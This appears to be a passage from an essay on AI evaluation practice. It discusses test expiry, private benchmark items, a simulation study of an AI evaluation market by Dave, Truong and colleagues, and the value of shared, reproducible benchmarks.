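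Those evaluators know that the world is changing and allow for it. Real evaluators may not, and an expiry date would remind them to. But the date won't help if evaluators renew the test by looking at the same record of adoptions. They would need fresh checks, preferably from people who hadn't seen that record. Expiry also retires good tests and makes results harder to compare over time. Running the old and new tests on the same models for a while would reduce the second problem but require extra runs.

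### Keeping test items private

Private test items are meant to keep developers from training their models on a test's questions or otherwise tailoring the models to the test, which creates a flaw shared by everyone who uses it. They don't stop evaluators from copying one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore what else private items might do. The simulation has six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. Language models play the developers, regulator and funders over 40 simulated months, while fixed rules govern the rest.

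Each simulated AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each of 13 benchmarks gives them different weights. The researchers compared each benchmark's published scores with the satisfaction of customers with matching needs. When all items became private, the gap between scores and satisfaction narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those three in all ten runs.

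The widening happened because the private items measured a slightly different mixture of abilities from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mainly measured knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning, at which the simulated models were better, so scores rose even though customers were no happier. When the private items used the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. An evaluator that writes secret questions should therefore check that they measure the same thing as the published ones.

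Dave and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test, not as predictions about any real market. They chose the benchmarks' weights themselves, and a different starting set of benchmarks changed which gaps widened. Four of the 13 results reversed when customers cared mostly about safety. The simulation also has only one evaluator, so it can't show whether keeping test items private would make cascades more or less likely. Privacy could plausibly make cascades more likely, because outsiders who can't read a test's items have less evidence of their own. Letting a few independent auditors read the items and publish their opinions would help.

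### The case for shared tests

Evaluators can judge a test independently and still all use it. Dave and colleagues call benchmarks some of the most influential "coordination devices" in AI research, because a lasting benchmark gives researchers a common idea of progress. A buyer comparing two models needs scores from the same test, and a regulator would struggle to set a threshold if every developer chose its own scale.

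Sharing tests also saves money that evaluators could spend on checking them. If 21 evaluators each build a test, they pay for 21 sets of questions, graders and human comparisons, and each test may be checked only by its builder. New benchmarks reduced concentration in the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, but many unchecked tests would be a poor substitute for a few that many people had examined separately.

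Shared tests also make results reproducible. When two evaluators run the same test on the same model and get different scores, at least one of them has a reason to investigate. The Center for AI Safety could check its SWE-Bench Pro set-up this way because OpenAI had already published scores.
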